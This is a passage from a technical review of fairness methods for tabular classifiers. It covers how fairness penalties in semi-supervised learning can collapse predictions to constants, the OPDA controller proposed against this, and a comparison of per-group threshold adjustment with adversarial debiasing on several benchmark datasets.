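Predictions can also collapse without an adversary. Liang and Li (2026), in *Avoiding Structural Failure Modes in Tabular Fair SSL*, found drift to constant predictions in semi-supervised learning, where only some of the training records have labels. The model labels the remaining records itself and trains on those "pseudo-labels", but only where its confidence exceeds a threshold τ, such as 0.95. The fairness penalty penalizes differences between the groups' average predictions.

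They describe two ways this fails. In "masking collapse", the penalty draws predictions towards the middle, so few pass the confidence threshold and the model stops learning from the unlabelled data. In "trivial saturation", the model drifts to a constant prediction, which is useless but has almost no fairness violation. The model can make that prediction with high confidence, so the share of records that pass the threshold can stay high, and monitoring that share alone would miss the failure.

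A proposition explains the first. Suppose the model outputs a constant c between 1 − τ and τ, which means between 0.05 and 0.95 when τ = 0.95. No prediction is confident enough to become a pseudo-label, and this remains true after a small change in the weights. The loss on the unlabelled data is therefore exactly zero near the constant, and so is its gradient. The labelled records still supply a gradient that can move the model away, so the proposition shows only that the unlabelled loss does not help it escape. It does not prove that training gets stuck.

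The form of the penalty may explain the second failure. Liang and Li use the absolute difference between the groups' average predictions, not the squared difference, so the penalty grows in proportion to ε near a constant predictor. With this penalty, a constant is the best predictor in the single-feature example at any weight of 2 or more. With more features, a useful predictor usually exists at every weight, but the penalty still discourages movement in most of the directions that lead to it.

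On Adult, a fixed fairness weight of 100 produced masking collapse, with only 2% of predictions passing the confidence threshold. The clearest cases of saturation came from ACSIncome, a newer census dataset, when the weight was set by a proportional-integral (PI) controller, which responds to both the current fairness violation and the total accumulated over time. Saturation reached 100% at five of six target levels with all five pseudo-labelling methods tested. A likely reason is that the accumulated total keeps raising the weight until the violation reaches the target. Constant predictions always meet the target, and the controller has no measure of usefulness that would stop the weight from rising.

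The proposed alternative, Online Primal-Dual Allocation (OPDA), does have one. It divides a total budget B between two penalties:

fairness weight = Bπ, stability weight = B(1 − π)

The stability penalty rewards confident predictions, which keeps pseudo-labels available. After each pass through the data, B rises if the fairness violation has fallen by more than the usual noise, and falls if the F1 score on validation data has dropped by more than the noise. The share π shifts towards stability when pseudo-labels become scarce or inaccurate, and a lower limit keeps both penalties active. The same validation check could control an adversary weight, but it can miss a collapse. The update subtracts the loss of usefulness from the gain in fairness, so B can keep rising during a collapse if the fairness gain is larger.

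OPDA avoided the degenerate results, partly by allowing more unfairness. On the income label in Adult, it had an F1 score of 0.69 and a parity gap of 21 points, while a fixed weight of 10 had an F1 score of 0.49 and a gap of 7 points. PCGrad, which removes conflicting parts of gradients much as the projection of Zhang and colleagues does, still produced some saturation on COMPAS, where OPDA produced none.

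Liang and Li call their experiments a diagnostic stress test, and the design limits what the results show about ordinary debiasing. On Adult, the model predicts 23 outputs, including type of employer and occupation, and having to be fair on all of them greatly increases the pressure on the predictor. The average F1 score over those outputs also barely distinguishes a collapsed model from a working one, because it was only 0.184 without any fairness penalty and 0.15 after masking collapse. OPDA scored 0.165, slightly closer to the collapsed value. The controllers it was compared with were deliberately simple. Masking collapse also cannot occur in ordinary adversarial debiasing, which has no confidence threshold.

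The saturation result is harder to dismiss because a growing penalty on group differences, with no check that predictions stayed useful, was enough to make them constant. Adversarial training adds its own instability, but any method that rewards equal predictions across groups shares this weakness.

### Adjusting thresholds after training

The last approach trains an ordinary model and then gives each group its own threshold. Thresholding starts from an informative model and leaves its soft predictions unchanged, so a poor choice of thresholds can be undone without retraining. For equalized odds, the method of Hardt and colleagues may also randomise between two thresholds so that both groups have the same true and false positive rates.

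Its results in recent comparisons are mixed. In the Adult experiments of *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, it had the smallest equal opportunity gap, 2.1 points, but its accuracy was 80.3%, which preserved only 48% of the gain over a constant prediction. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, tested it alongside adversarial debiasing on four datasets. Each cell below gives the F1 score, apparently for the positive label, followed by the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates. The last column gives the F1 score of predicting "yes" for everyone, calculated from the base rates.

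| Dataset | Ordinary model | Adversarial | Group thresholds | "Yes" for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.830, 0.333 | 0.827, 0.217 | 0.819, 0.294 | 0.824 |
| Adult | 0.669, 0.142 | 0.657, 0.147 | 0.667, 0.175 | 0.39 |
| Bank marketing | 0.538, 0.076 | 0.540, 0.067 | 0.253, 0.052 | 0.21 |

Group thresholds preserved the F1 score on Adult but did not make the model fairer. On bank marketing, they made the model somewhat fairer but cut the F1 score by more than half, to slightly above that of a model that always predicts "yes". The German credit scores are not very informative, since approving everyone would score about as well as any of the models. On COMPAS, the ordinary, adversarial and threshold-adjusted models all had an F1 score of 0.967. Models on that dataset are usually right about two thirds of the time, so one of the features probably revealed the label.

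Thresholds can also produce a near-useless model, as the bank marketing result shows. To equalise both rates exactly, the method must use a point that both groups' scores can reach. If one group's scores are weak, that point is close to the line where all constant predictions lie. Only about 12% of the bank's customers have a positive label, so the rates are also hard to estimate, and the F1 score varied widely between test folds.

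This is consistent with the proof by Wilms and Heitz that group-specific thresholds give the best trade-offs. The proof assumes the true probabilities are known and covers every degree of fairness, whereas Popoola and Sheppard used estimated scores and tested one attempt at full equality. Accepting a small gap between groups often preserves much of the accuracy.

The main obstacle is still that each person's group must be known, and using that information may be unlawful. A single new threshold for everyone avoids this problem. It can't equalise the groups by itself, but it may be enough to repair debiased models that still rank people well, such as those on KDD Census.
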